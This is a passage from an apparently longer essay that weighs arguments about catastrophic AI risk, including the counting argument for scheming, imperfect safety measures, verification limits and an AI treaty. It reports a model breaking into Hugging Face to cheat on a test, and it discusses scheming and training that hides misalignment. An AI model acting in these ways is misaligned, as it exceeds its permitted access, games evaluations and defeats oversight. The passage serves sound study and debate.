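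The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed repairing the principle by applying it only to whatever explains the rest. Under this rule, counting goals might be justified if an AI system had a separate component that stored its goal and drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have one, because a planner that can serve any goal is hard to learn and training usually does better by shaping the whole network for its task. In their view, a goal is just a convenient description of how a system tends to behave. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI is their main target, answers that goals do explain some behaviour. People buy a flight to New York because they want to go there, he argues, and an AI system that planned in the same way would have goals in the same sense.

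### Why neural networks do more than memorise

Carlsmith's report concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, because pleasing its trainers now would help it pursue that goal afterwards. A system that behaves well without scheming needs much more specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so according to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

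Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. By this argument, training should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalise. A network must behave in a fairly specific way to do well on new examples, but it can do almost anything on them if it overfits.

They illustrate this with a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that correctly answer all 992 problems in the training set is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give arbitrary answers to the remaining problems, so a typical one answers about one in 20,000 of those correctly. If training picked from these functions at random, the network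 would be useless on new sums, but in practice such networks generalise.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, showed this by deliberately training networks to do badly on new data. These networks got almost all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. In one such experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, although there were bad solutions nearby. The rule "training will probably produce whichever kind of function is most numerous" is therefore false.

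The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, agrees that the counting argument "proves too much" and says a better one would have to count settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape its behaviour. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones, so counting settings can correctly predict that networks generalise. Evan Hubinger told Belrose and Pope that he had always had this kind of count in mind, but he accepts that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to carry it out for scheming. Turner thinks the argument provides practically no evidence until somebody does.

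Carlsmith replies that a rough count can be reasonable when there is nothing better to go on. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Now suppose that the week before, Bob could choose from a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and he played golf. Counting the options would have led to the wrong guess about that outing, but it still seems reasonable to expect that he ate Chinese food on Saturday. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been sensible to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tested for it.

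Carlsmith also questions whether the success of neural networks is relevant to scheming. A schemer answers new questions well because doing so serves its plans. Networks' ability to generalise therefore doesn't count against schemers unless critics can name something that training favours and schemers lack. This seems to me the hardest point for Belrose and Pope to answer.

Others reply that researchers avoided overfitting only after working on it, and that nobody has yet done the equivalent work on scheming. This reply has some merit. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks never generalise worse than narrow ones, the opposite of what the counting argument predicts, but a footnote adds that this holds when engineers scale the training settings in a particular way. Scheming is also harder to fix by the same methods, because an overfitted network fails visibly on new data, whereas a schemer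 would try to pass every test.

### When a count is evidence

Every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning, so counting the tickets is enough to work out the odds. In the restaurant example, a count is weak evidence, and a single fact about Bob's tastes could outweigh it. When a process is known to strongly favour the less numerous kind of outcome, as training favours functions that generalise, the count is no evidence.

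In May 2026 users of LessWrong, a forum for debates about AI and reasoning, discussed where AI goals belong on this scale. One side used Bertrand's problem to argue that counting possible goals means little without knowing how training selects them. The other replied that friendly goals are a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any natural way of counting, unless someone builds friendliness into the counting method. The first side answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection has made legs common.

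Both sides came to accept that a count provides some evidence, and that it matters less the further it is from how developers train their systems. Purely as an illustration, the defender of counting suggested that the chance of a random superintelligent network being friendly might be astronomically small, but that training on human data might raise it to about 20 per cent, and further training to about 50. If facts about training can change the estimate that much, the estimate depends very little on the count.

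An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, suggests that some mistakes a system learns in training are easy to correct. They trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the system learned the intended one. However, the system was far too simple to scheme, and its designers knew what mistake it had made.

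More recent incidents involve much more capable systems. By early August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed within a few weeks that a model had broken into another organisation's systems. These incidents are better evidence than any count, because they involve systems that developers have trained and show that training does not reliably prevent behaviour the developers would forbid. They are weaker evidence that the systems have goals of their own. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, notes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told its model to attempt advanced attacks, and that the model broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Cheating to get a better score is misaligned, but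 it is close to what training rewards and much less strange than a goal picked at random from all possible goals would be.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. To support such a low figure, they would need good evidence that training works against schemers, as well as refutations of the arguments for scheming. They only sketch this evidence briefly. For example, they note that networks tend to change their outputs gradually as their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a chance to escape. Carlsmith also describes routes to scheming that rely less on counting. A system might acquire a crude goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and later behave well to protect that goal.

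### Would the basic case condemn corporations?

Katja Grace's objection concerns the whole basic case for catastrophe. Grace rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems, roughly as follows:

1. Corporations are goal-directed, since they act to bring about outcomes such as higher revenue.
2. Their goals differ from what people want, and nobody has a reliable way to give them exactly the right ones.
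3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they will be able to take control of the future.

The same argument would imply that corporations will very probably ruin the future. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems but says people don't generally see these as a threat to humanity's existence. Perhaps corporations are safer because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. If so, Grace wants the argument about AI to include these differences so that it doesn't also apply to corporations.

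The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein accept that demand and reply that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. AI systems could keep improving without these limits.

Corporations and superintelligence also differ in the kind of ability they have. Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that thinks faster than people, superintelligence that combines many minds, and superintelligence that thinks better. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the second kind but still fall short of it. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* likewise argues that they surpass individuals only on work that many people can do side by side. A company can test thousands of chemicals at once,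 but on a problem that one mind has to solve, it does about as well as its best employee. The comparison was still common enough in October 2026 that Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "Seriously, please, stop" in response to it in *AI #189*.

These differences are good reasons to treat the cases separately, but they also make the argument about AI harder to complete. Anyone making it now has to show that AI systems will become more powerful than humanity as a whole, including its governments and the AI tools that people control, and not just more intelligent than any individual. Grace points out that people's power comes mostly from what societies build up and share. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, so a system somewhat more intelligent than him probably wouldn't outdo such a project alone.

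Jenner and Treutlein expect developers to keep going until that happens, because people want increasingly difficult things. If one party uses AI to win an election, for example, its rivals will want a more capable system to beat it. A critic of their reply noted that people's defenses would improve too. Weapons have made soldiers far more powerful, but no single soldier can take over the world, because the others are armed too. Whether this comparison is reassuring depends on whether AI systems would keep one another in check or cooperate against people.

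Another answer to Grace is to accept more of the parallel conclusion. Governments are more powerful than corporations and have a much worse record. Some have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power and caused disasters for millions of people. Corporations might be less dangerous partly because governments restrain them. Common Dreams makes the point more polemically, describing the nightmare of superintelligence as "a portrait of the boardroom with the clock speed turned up" and blaming slavery and famine on the kind of intelligence that society rewards.

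This reply shows that the basic case was right about the danger of powerful organisations with unsuitable goals. But no government has ruled everyone or lasted for ever, and humanity has survived all of them so far. Their record is much better evidence for a serious risk than for near-certain ruin. Grace similarly thinks that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that the argument doesn't show it to be overwhelmingly likely.

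### "Nobody can prove it safe"

Some people think it is a mistake to build superintelligence even if a catastrophe is unlikely. A simple form of their argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can prove that a superintelligence would be safe.
2. Nobody should build anything until somebody has proved it safe.

The precautionary argument concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, takes a different position. MIRI's *The Problem* says that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and someone who believes that doesn't need premise 2. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) appeals to a possibility instead, saying that no country has an interest in AI that "could wipe out humanity".

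Premise 2 would have forbidden most technologies. Kaplan's reply to Miotti in Persuasion mentions railways, aviation, nuclear energy and gene splicing, all of which governments chose to regulate. Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet societies keep them. The premise can also be used against its supporters, because nobody can prove that a ban on advanced AI would be safe. A ban might leave people without the tools to stop a pandemic or an asteroid.

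Defenders therefore limit the rule to technologies that could cause irreversible harm to all humanity, with no opportunity to learn by trial and error. In a passage that appears in Shapira's *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, The Cosmopolitan Globalist argues similarly that the best anyone can hope for is AI that is "not 100 percent safe", and that this is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

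The added conditions do exclude the easy counterexamples. Car crashes do terrible harm, but each one involves few people, and the rest of society can respond with seat belts and drink-driving laws. Researchers can try a vaccine on a small group before giving it to millions. The conditions also matter in themselves, because people can tolerate mistakes that they will be able to correct.

The first atomic test in 1945 is a harder case. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been irreversible and global, and which they could not safely try beforehand. They went ahead because their calculations indicated that the reaction could not sustain itself. If that decision was reasonable, even the restricted rule should require strong grounds for confidence rather than proof. Defenders can accept this change, since nobody has a comparable calculation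 of what a superintelligence would do.

The restricted rule must also require a credible way for the harm to happen. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan likens extinction by AI to the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow and wipe people out. If a mere possibility were enough, the rule would forbid radio broadcasts, because hostile aliens might detect them. AI is different only if there is a positive reason to expect danger, such as the arguments about goals and control in the basic case. Precaution can lower the probability of harm needed to justify a ban, but it cannot replace those arguments.

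The most disputed condition is whether there would be any opportunity for trial and error. The July break-in was a failure that people survived, and both companies fixed the flaws the model had exploited. Developers may learn a lot from failures like this before they build anything able to take control. Jenner and Treutlein worry that safety methods could work well up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. If a system can recognise when it is too weak to succeed, its good behaviour during that period would be little evidence of what it will do later.

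### Swapping "save humanity" for "destroy humanity"

Kaplan also gives a much quicker answer to the case for catastrophe, telling readers of Persuasion to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and "note how much more plausible it seems". Although this resembles a parallel argument, it doesn't show that the original proves too much, because nobody knows the new conclusion to be false. Kaplan himself thinks AI may well help save humanity.

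The two claims can also both be true. AI could develop a universal vaccine in one decade and take control in the next, so evidence for the first does little to rule out the second.

More importantly, the argument that AI would destroy humanity stops working if "destroy" is replaced with "save". In the basic case, a system with almost any ambitious goal gathers resources to pursue it, so it could destroy humanity without caring about people either way, much as builders destroy an anthill that is in the way. But to save humanity from an asteroid, a system would have to be aiming at that or at something that depended on it, and a system with a randomly chosen goal would have no general reason to do so.

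The swap does work against someone who argues that governments should ban AI merely because it could destroy humanity. By the same reasoning, governments should build AI because it could save humanity, and a bare possibility cannot justify both policies. Kaplan's more detailed example is better than the slogan. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but the same AI might help develop a vaccine, so a ban could remove the defence along with the threat. How much this counts against a ban depends on whether people could make and distribute the vaccine before the virus spread, and on whether less capable AI could design the vaccine.

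## The nirvana fallacy, and when perfection really is required

The nirvana fallacy is rejecting a real option because it falls short of an ideal that is not available. Critics often reject AI safety measures this way, without asking what would happen if nobody adopted them. The same mistake can occur in debates about banning advanced AI. Both a ban and the lack of one could do harm, so finding a flaw in either policy does not settle which is better.

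### Comparing institutions with an ideal

The name comes from economics. In *Information and Efficiency*, Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised economists who compared an existing institution with an ideal one and concluded from any gap that the existing one was inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and proposed comparing real institutions with one another instead. In a passage quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he still allowed economists to use an ideal as a yardstick, as long as they measured every practical option against it.

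Demsetz was criticising economists who favoured government intervention. His main example was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other non-profit body should therefore finance research. Demsetz objected that studying only the market cannot show whether the government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares such reasoning to that of a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other. The objection applies equally to someone who finds a flaw in a government programme and concludes that the market would do better.

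Demsetz named three errors that the nirvana approach encourages:

- The grass is always greener. This is the assumption that an alternative works better when nobody has examined it. For example, evidence that AI companies test their own models badly doesn't show that government inspectors would test them well.
- The free lunch. This is treating every shortfall as waste and ignoring what it would cost to remove. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig up, and nobody calls that inefficient.
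- People could be different. This is condemning an arrangement because it would work better if people behaved unlike people. Insured people take less care, for instance, and a sensible insurance scheme has to allow for that.

The perfect solution fallacy is narrower than the nirvana fallacy. It means rejecting a measure because part of the problem would remain, as in "Seat belts are pointless, because people who wear them still die in crashes." The nirvana fallacy can involve other ideals, such as speed. If no instant safety test exists, rejecting a slow one because an instant one would be better is a nirvana fallacy, even if the slow test finds every fault.

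A critic who objects that a test's drawbacks outweigh its benefits commits neither fallacy, because the critic is comparing using the test with not using it, and both are real options. The critic may still be wrong, but only by misjudging the drawbacks or the benefits.

### The comparative test

The comparative test judges an option against the other options actually available, including doing nothing. For a single measure, it comes down to a simple rule. Adopt the measure if

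(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C* + *H*

Here *p*₀ is the chance of a catastrophe without the measure, *p*₁ is the chance with it, and *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be. The left-hand side is the expected harm the measure prevents. *C* is what the measure costs, and *H* is the expected harm it causes. If people can adopt only one of several measures, they should choose the one whose left-hand side exceeds its right-hand side by the most.

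Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, and a measure would cut it to 1 per cent. The chance of surviving 30 years would rise from about 55 per cent (0.98³⁰) to about 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). The measure would prevent a catastrophe in about 19 of every 100 such cases, although a critic could fairly call the remaining 26 per cent risk appalling. To justify rejecting the measure, the critic would have to show that its costs and side effects are worse than a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe, or that a better measure is available.

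### Yampolskiy's "perpetual safety machine"

Some people think that superintelligence is an exception, because anything short of perfect control would eventually fail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, defends this view in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He argues that lasting control of a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind arguments on that podcast, including ones that speakers left implicit. In a shortened form, Yampolskiy's are:

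1. AI systems will keep learning, modifying themselves and dealing with malicious people.
2. Permanent safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs, and nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
3. After an existential catastrophe, there is no second chance.

He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. That is plausible, but nobody can guarantee that nuclear weapons will never destroy civilisation either. The stronger claim that a catastrophe is practically certain depends on how the risk adds up over time.

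If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, however small the risk is. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival drops below 1 per cent after about 460 years. But suppose the risk starts at 2 per cent and halves every year. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then

(1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × … ≈ 0.96

The long-run chance of survival stays near 96 per cent because the yearly risks add up to only 4 per cent. In general, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum and disaster is not certain in any year.

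If the risk falls more slowly, that may not be enough to make indefinite survival possible. If it is 2 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of the first year's risk in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving forever is then zero, though the chance of surviving the first million years is about 75 per cent.

Yampolskiy's argument therefore needs a further premise, that people cannot keep reducing the risk fast enough. He argues that more computing power reliably produces more capable AI, but ten times as much money for safety research does not produce ten times as much safety, so the gap keeps growing. This is a good reason to worry about the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what people, and the AI systems that help them, could achieve over centuries. One of his own papers, on controlling AI, includes a warning that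 calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

He also points out that a system might make a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. That is about three billion billion, so an error rate of one in a billion billion would still produce about three errors. But most errors are not catastrophes, and the decisions are not independent. Someone who walks past a thousand strangers has a thousand chances to attack one, but this doesn't make an attack likely, because the same character shapes every decision. Similarly, a system with sound goals might never come close to causing a catastrophe, while a system with bad goals might cause one at the first opportunity.

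The argument also applies beyond AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *designing for perpetual control* accepts that people could not control far more intelligent systems for long, but notes that humanity is also a "perpetual learning machine" that has to control itself. Yampolskiy would prefer not to build superintelligence at all and to get most of the benefits from narrower systems. If there is a constant yearly chance that somebody builds it anyway, that policy will also fail in the long run.

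The best reason to treat superintelligence differently is the premise that there is no second chance. Like the precautionary argument, this premise depends largely on whether people can learn from smaller failures first. Koçak and colleagues find that this is one of the main disagreements between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the risks manageable. The two agree about what current systems can do, and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether failures will be recoverable.

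Yampolskiy avoids the nirvana fallacy because he compares superintelligence with a real alternative. He doubts that people will choose that alternative, so he thinks almost any safety work is worth doing. He even supports regulation that he regards as largely "security theater", because it would slow development. But someone who infers from his argument that safety research is pointless commits the fallacy, because delaying a catastrophe has value even if it is eventually certain. Cutting a constant yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent doubles the average wait from 50 years to 100.

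### What undecidability leaves open

Yampolskiy says that mathematical proofs can never make us 100 per cent sure that an AI system is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) tried to establish something similar in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

1. Suppose that such a procedure exists.
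2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful if and only if *T* finishes.
4. The procedure could therefore tell us whether any program will ever finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

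In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, is true. Someone could watch it run for a million steps without learning whether it is safe. Anyone who watches a program for long enough will eventually see any violation it commits, but no method can prove the safety of every safe program.

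These results apply to procedures that have to be right about every program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and this is easy for one that prints "hello" and stops. No procedure can certify every possible autopilot, but an airline only has to certify the ones it uses. A gatekeeper can also refuse every program it cannot certify, so that it turns away some safe programs but never admits one that breaks the rules.

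Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that difficult cases were rare, but a program designed to defeat a given checker can always do so. The rarity isn't very reassuring, since a misaligned AI system might write such a program. The option of refusing is more useful because it works against these programs too. But a gatekeeper can only enforce rules that are written precisely, and "do not harm people" is much harder to define precisely than "do not delete this file".

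Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems from parts already proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. They admit that the main difficulty is defining "unacceptable".

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could work for a superintelligence. Engineers have verified software for tasks like train scheduling, but a system that helps end epidemics or poverty would need to run far more varied programs and take in information about the whole world. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about what useful systems require and does not follow from the theorem. They also accept that a checker's error rate could, at best, be as small as anyone likes, though never zero. Such a checker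 could easily pass the comparative test.

The most ambitious version of the argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. But no general procedure can tell whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting certificates of safety.

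That conclusion goes too far if it covers every individual system. Consider a program that rewrites itself each day so that it prints the next whole number. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof shows that it will never do anything except print numbers. Gumbau Mezquita could correctly answer that this program is not a general intelligence, but would then need a separate reason to think that no general intelligence could restrict itself to changes it can prove safe.

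### Good reasons to reject an imperfect measure

Some imperfect measures do fail the comparative test. A measure may be useless below a certain threshold, like a bridge that reaches only nine-tenths of the way across a river. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, argues in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its controls, however small. If so, closing most of the holes would leave the risk unchanged (*p*₁ = *p*₀).

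This argument is more convincing for a superintelligence than for weaker systems, which might miss the remaining hole or give themselves away while looking for it. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect but some things are "good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology develops.

Hunt also argues that leaky safety measures encourage reckless development, because people assume that somebody will fix the leaks in time. This false confidence can outweigh a real benefit. Suppose a test cuts each new model's risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the developer responds by releasing three models instead of one. The total risk rises from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. A critic who uses this argument against a real test needs evidence that the developer would have been more cautious without the test.

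The more good a safety measure does, the more false confidence it takes to outweigh it. According to Hunt, Yampolskiy thinks that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Hunt suggested that the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Both estimates double the chance, but the gain in Yampolskiy's is ten billion times larger, so it would take far more recklessness to cancel it out.

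A partial step can also make things worse even if nobody becomes overconfident. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not bring an improvement. For example, a monopoly might pollute a river. Ideally, there would be both competition and clean water. But monopolies tend to produce less than competing companies would, so this one also pollutes less. If nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly might do more harm than good.

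Similarly, safe AI has to follow its users' instructions reliably, and developers have to keep it away from criminals. If they cannot, making the AI more reliable will also make it more useful for crime. But the theory shows only that a partial step can backfire. Anyone who opposes a particular step still has to explain how it would do so.

### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a 2024 paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", offer the strongest argument that safety measures could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

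1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting only events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it happens.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

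It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. This argument compares adopting the measures with doing without them, so it is not the nirvana fallacy. Cappelen and colleagues do not oppose every precaution. Their objection does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because sterilisation does not help make the instruments more dangerous.

Optimists can reply that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, whose reliability has a limit. If so, the yearly risk could never fall below some minimum, which is the premise Yampolskiy needs. But a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. If two independent checks each miss one failure in a hundred, together they miss only one in ten thousand. Real checks are rarely independent,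 since one misunderstanding can defeat both, so it is unclear how far redundancy can reduce the risk.

They also argue that safety, unlike damage, requires precision. Hitting the centre of a dartboard gets harder as the centre shrinks, whereas a powerful system can do damage by acting at random. This argument is good for accidents but weaker for a system that takes control of the world and keeps it, because people would resist, and overcoming them would also require precision.

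A different reply is that the total harm matters more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should obviously do it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. But they object that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a worse one, as an attack on the village might put the town on its guard.

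That answer makes the argument depend on how people would react to an early disaster. The climber ends up on the ground when she falls, but after an AI disaster the models, the chips and the knowledge of how to build them would still exist. If developers carried on as before, going without safety measures would add an early disaster without preventing the later one. The smaller the early disaster, the less likely it would be to stop them. Cappelen and colleagues consider the related idea that only a larger failure would end the climbing for good. They call it somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

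People could also try to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues object that this may make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows quickly over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 then does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is (25 + 225) / 2, or 125 units. The objection therefore works only if limiting the damage spreads failures out in this way and doesn't reduce the damage enough to make up for it.

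They concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so they might be a good idea even if she fell from a greater height. Monitoring that lets people shut down a misbehaving AI system is like a handle, because it can limit the damage whenever the failure comes. Training a model to stop showing signs of misalignment, without removing the misalignment, is much more like chalk. It would hide the small failures that might have warned people, and developers would keep making the system more powerful.

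## Imperfect treaties, laws and safety tests

By the end of 2026, politicians and researchers had proposed several ways to restrain advanced AI. All of them had flaws, and critics often treated a flaw as enough reason to reject a proposal. Under the comparative test, a critic must also say what would happen if the proposal were rejected.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

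In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a milder measure, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, people would stay in control of AI systems, developers would be open about risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good.

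### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Jerry Kaplan, answering a call for a treaty in Persuasion, complains that people who fear superintelligence often propose "solutions that are both unrealistic and ineffectual". These are separate complaints, because a treaty is unrealistic if governments won't sign it and ineffectual if it wouldn't work once signed.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign their proposed treaty. That could change. In an October 2026 poll that josefely (2026) cites in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though people can think that without wanting a treaty.

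Kaplan prefers government standards and testing, which are a real alternative, so he does not commit the nirvana fallacy. But people often call a ban ineffective just because someone could secretly break it. That argument proves too much, because it would rule out almost every arms-control treaty. No treaty is "100% verifiable", as Woolf (2011) puts it in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

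In the 1970s American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which would also catch smaller violations that might need a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards were similar in practice. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the new INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a meaningful force of banned missiles. Inspectors did not have to find every hidden missile, because a handful would hardly have mattered between countries with thousands of warheads.

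Inspections can also deter violations. The CIA's *SALT II* defines verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* objected that verification had not deterred Soviet violations, which were often militarily significant. This kind of objection is sound because it holds the treaties to a standard that a real treaty could meet.

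The INF Treaty had a mixed record. By 1991 the two sides had eliminated all the missiles it covered. Inspections ended in 2001, and American officials learned of Russian violations after 2010 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). The United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty was a failure compared with a perfect one, but without any treaty those missiles might have stayed in place throughout.

A treaty on superintelligence would have to meet the same standard under harder conditions. A missile treaty can still work if inspectors miss a handful of missiles, but one secret AI project could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors may also have less time. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a secret project. They would find a three-year project about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a six-month project only about 16 per cent of the time. Scher and colleagues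 considered a requirement to dismantle the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to catch up. They decided against it because people would lose the AI systems they already use safely.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will do harm. Chips are physical, however, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, although most of the other methods they examine need years of research.

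Counting chips will become less useful if developers keep learning to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a dangerous system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years, and the treaty would let anyone keep that many without monitoring. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, observes that small, easily hidden things are the hardest to find. Because efficiency gains would weaken chip counting, the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would have to check those restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which seems much less reliable than counting chips.

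If inspectors find a violation, somebody still has to act on it. Ifft calls enforcement probably the weakest part of past agreements and gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples. The draft treaty provides for sanctions first and, if those fail, for disrupting the project by other means.

A critic can make a good case against a ban by arguing that a secret project would probably succeed before anyone could stop it. The critic could also argue that the treaty would do harm. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that people who wrongly believe a treaty has removed a threat are unlikely to look for better protection, and that a country may be tempted to cheat if it can't be caught. Both arguments address whether having the treaty would be better than not having it. Pointing out that some cheating would go undetected doesn't settle that question, because an imperfect treaty could still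 be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by ten years.

### "China will not comply"

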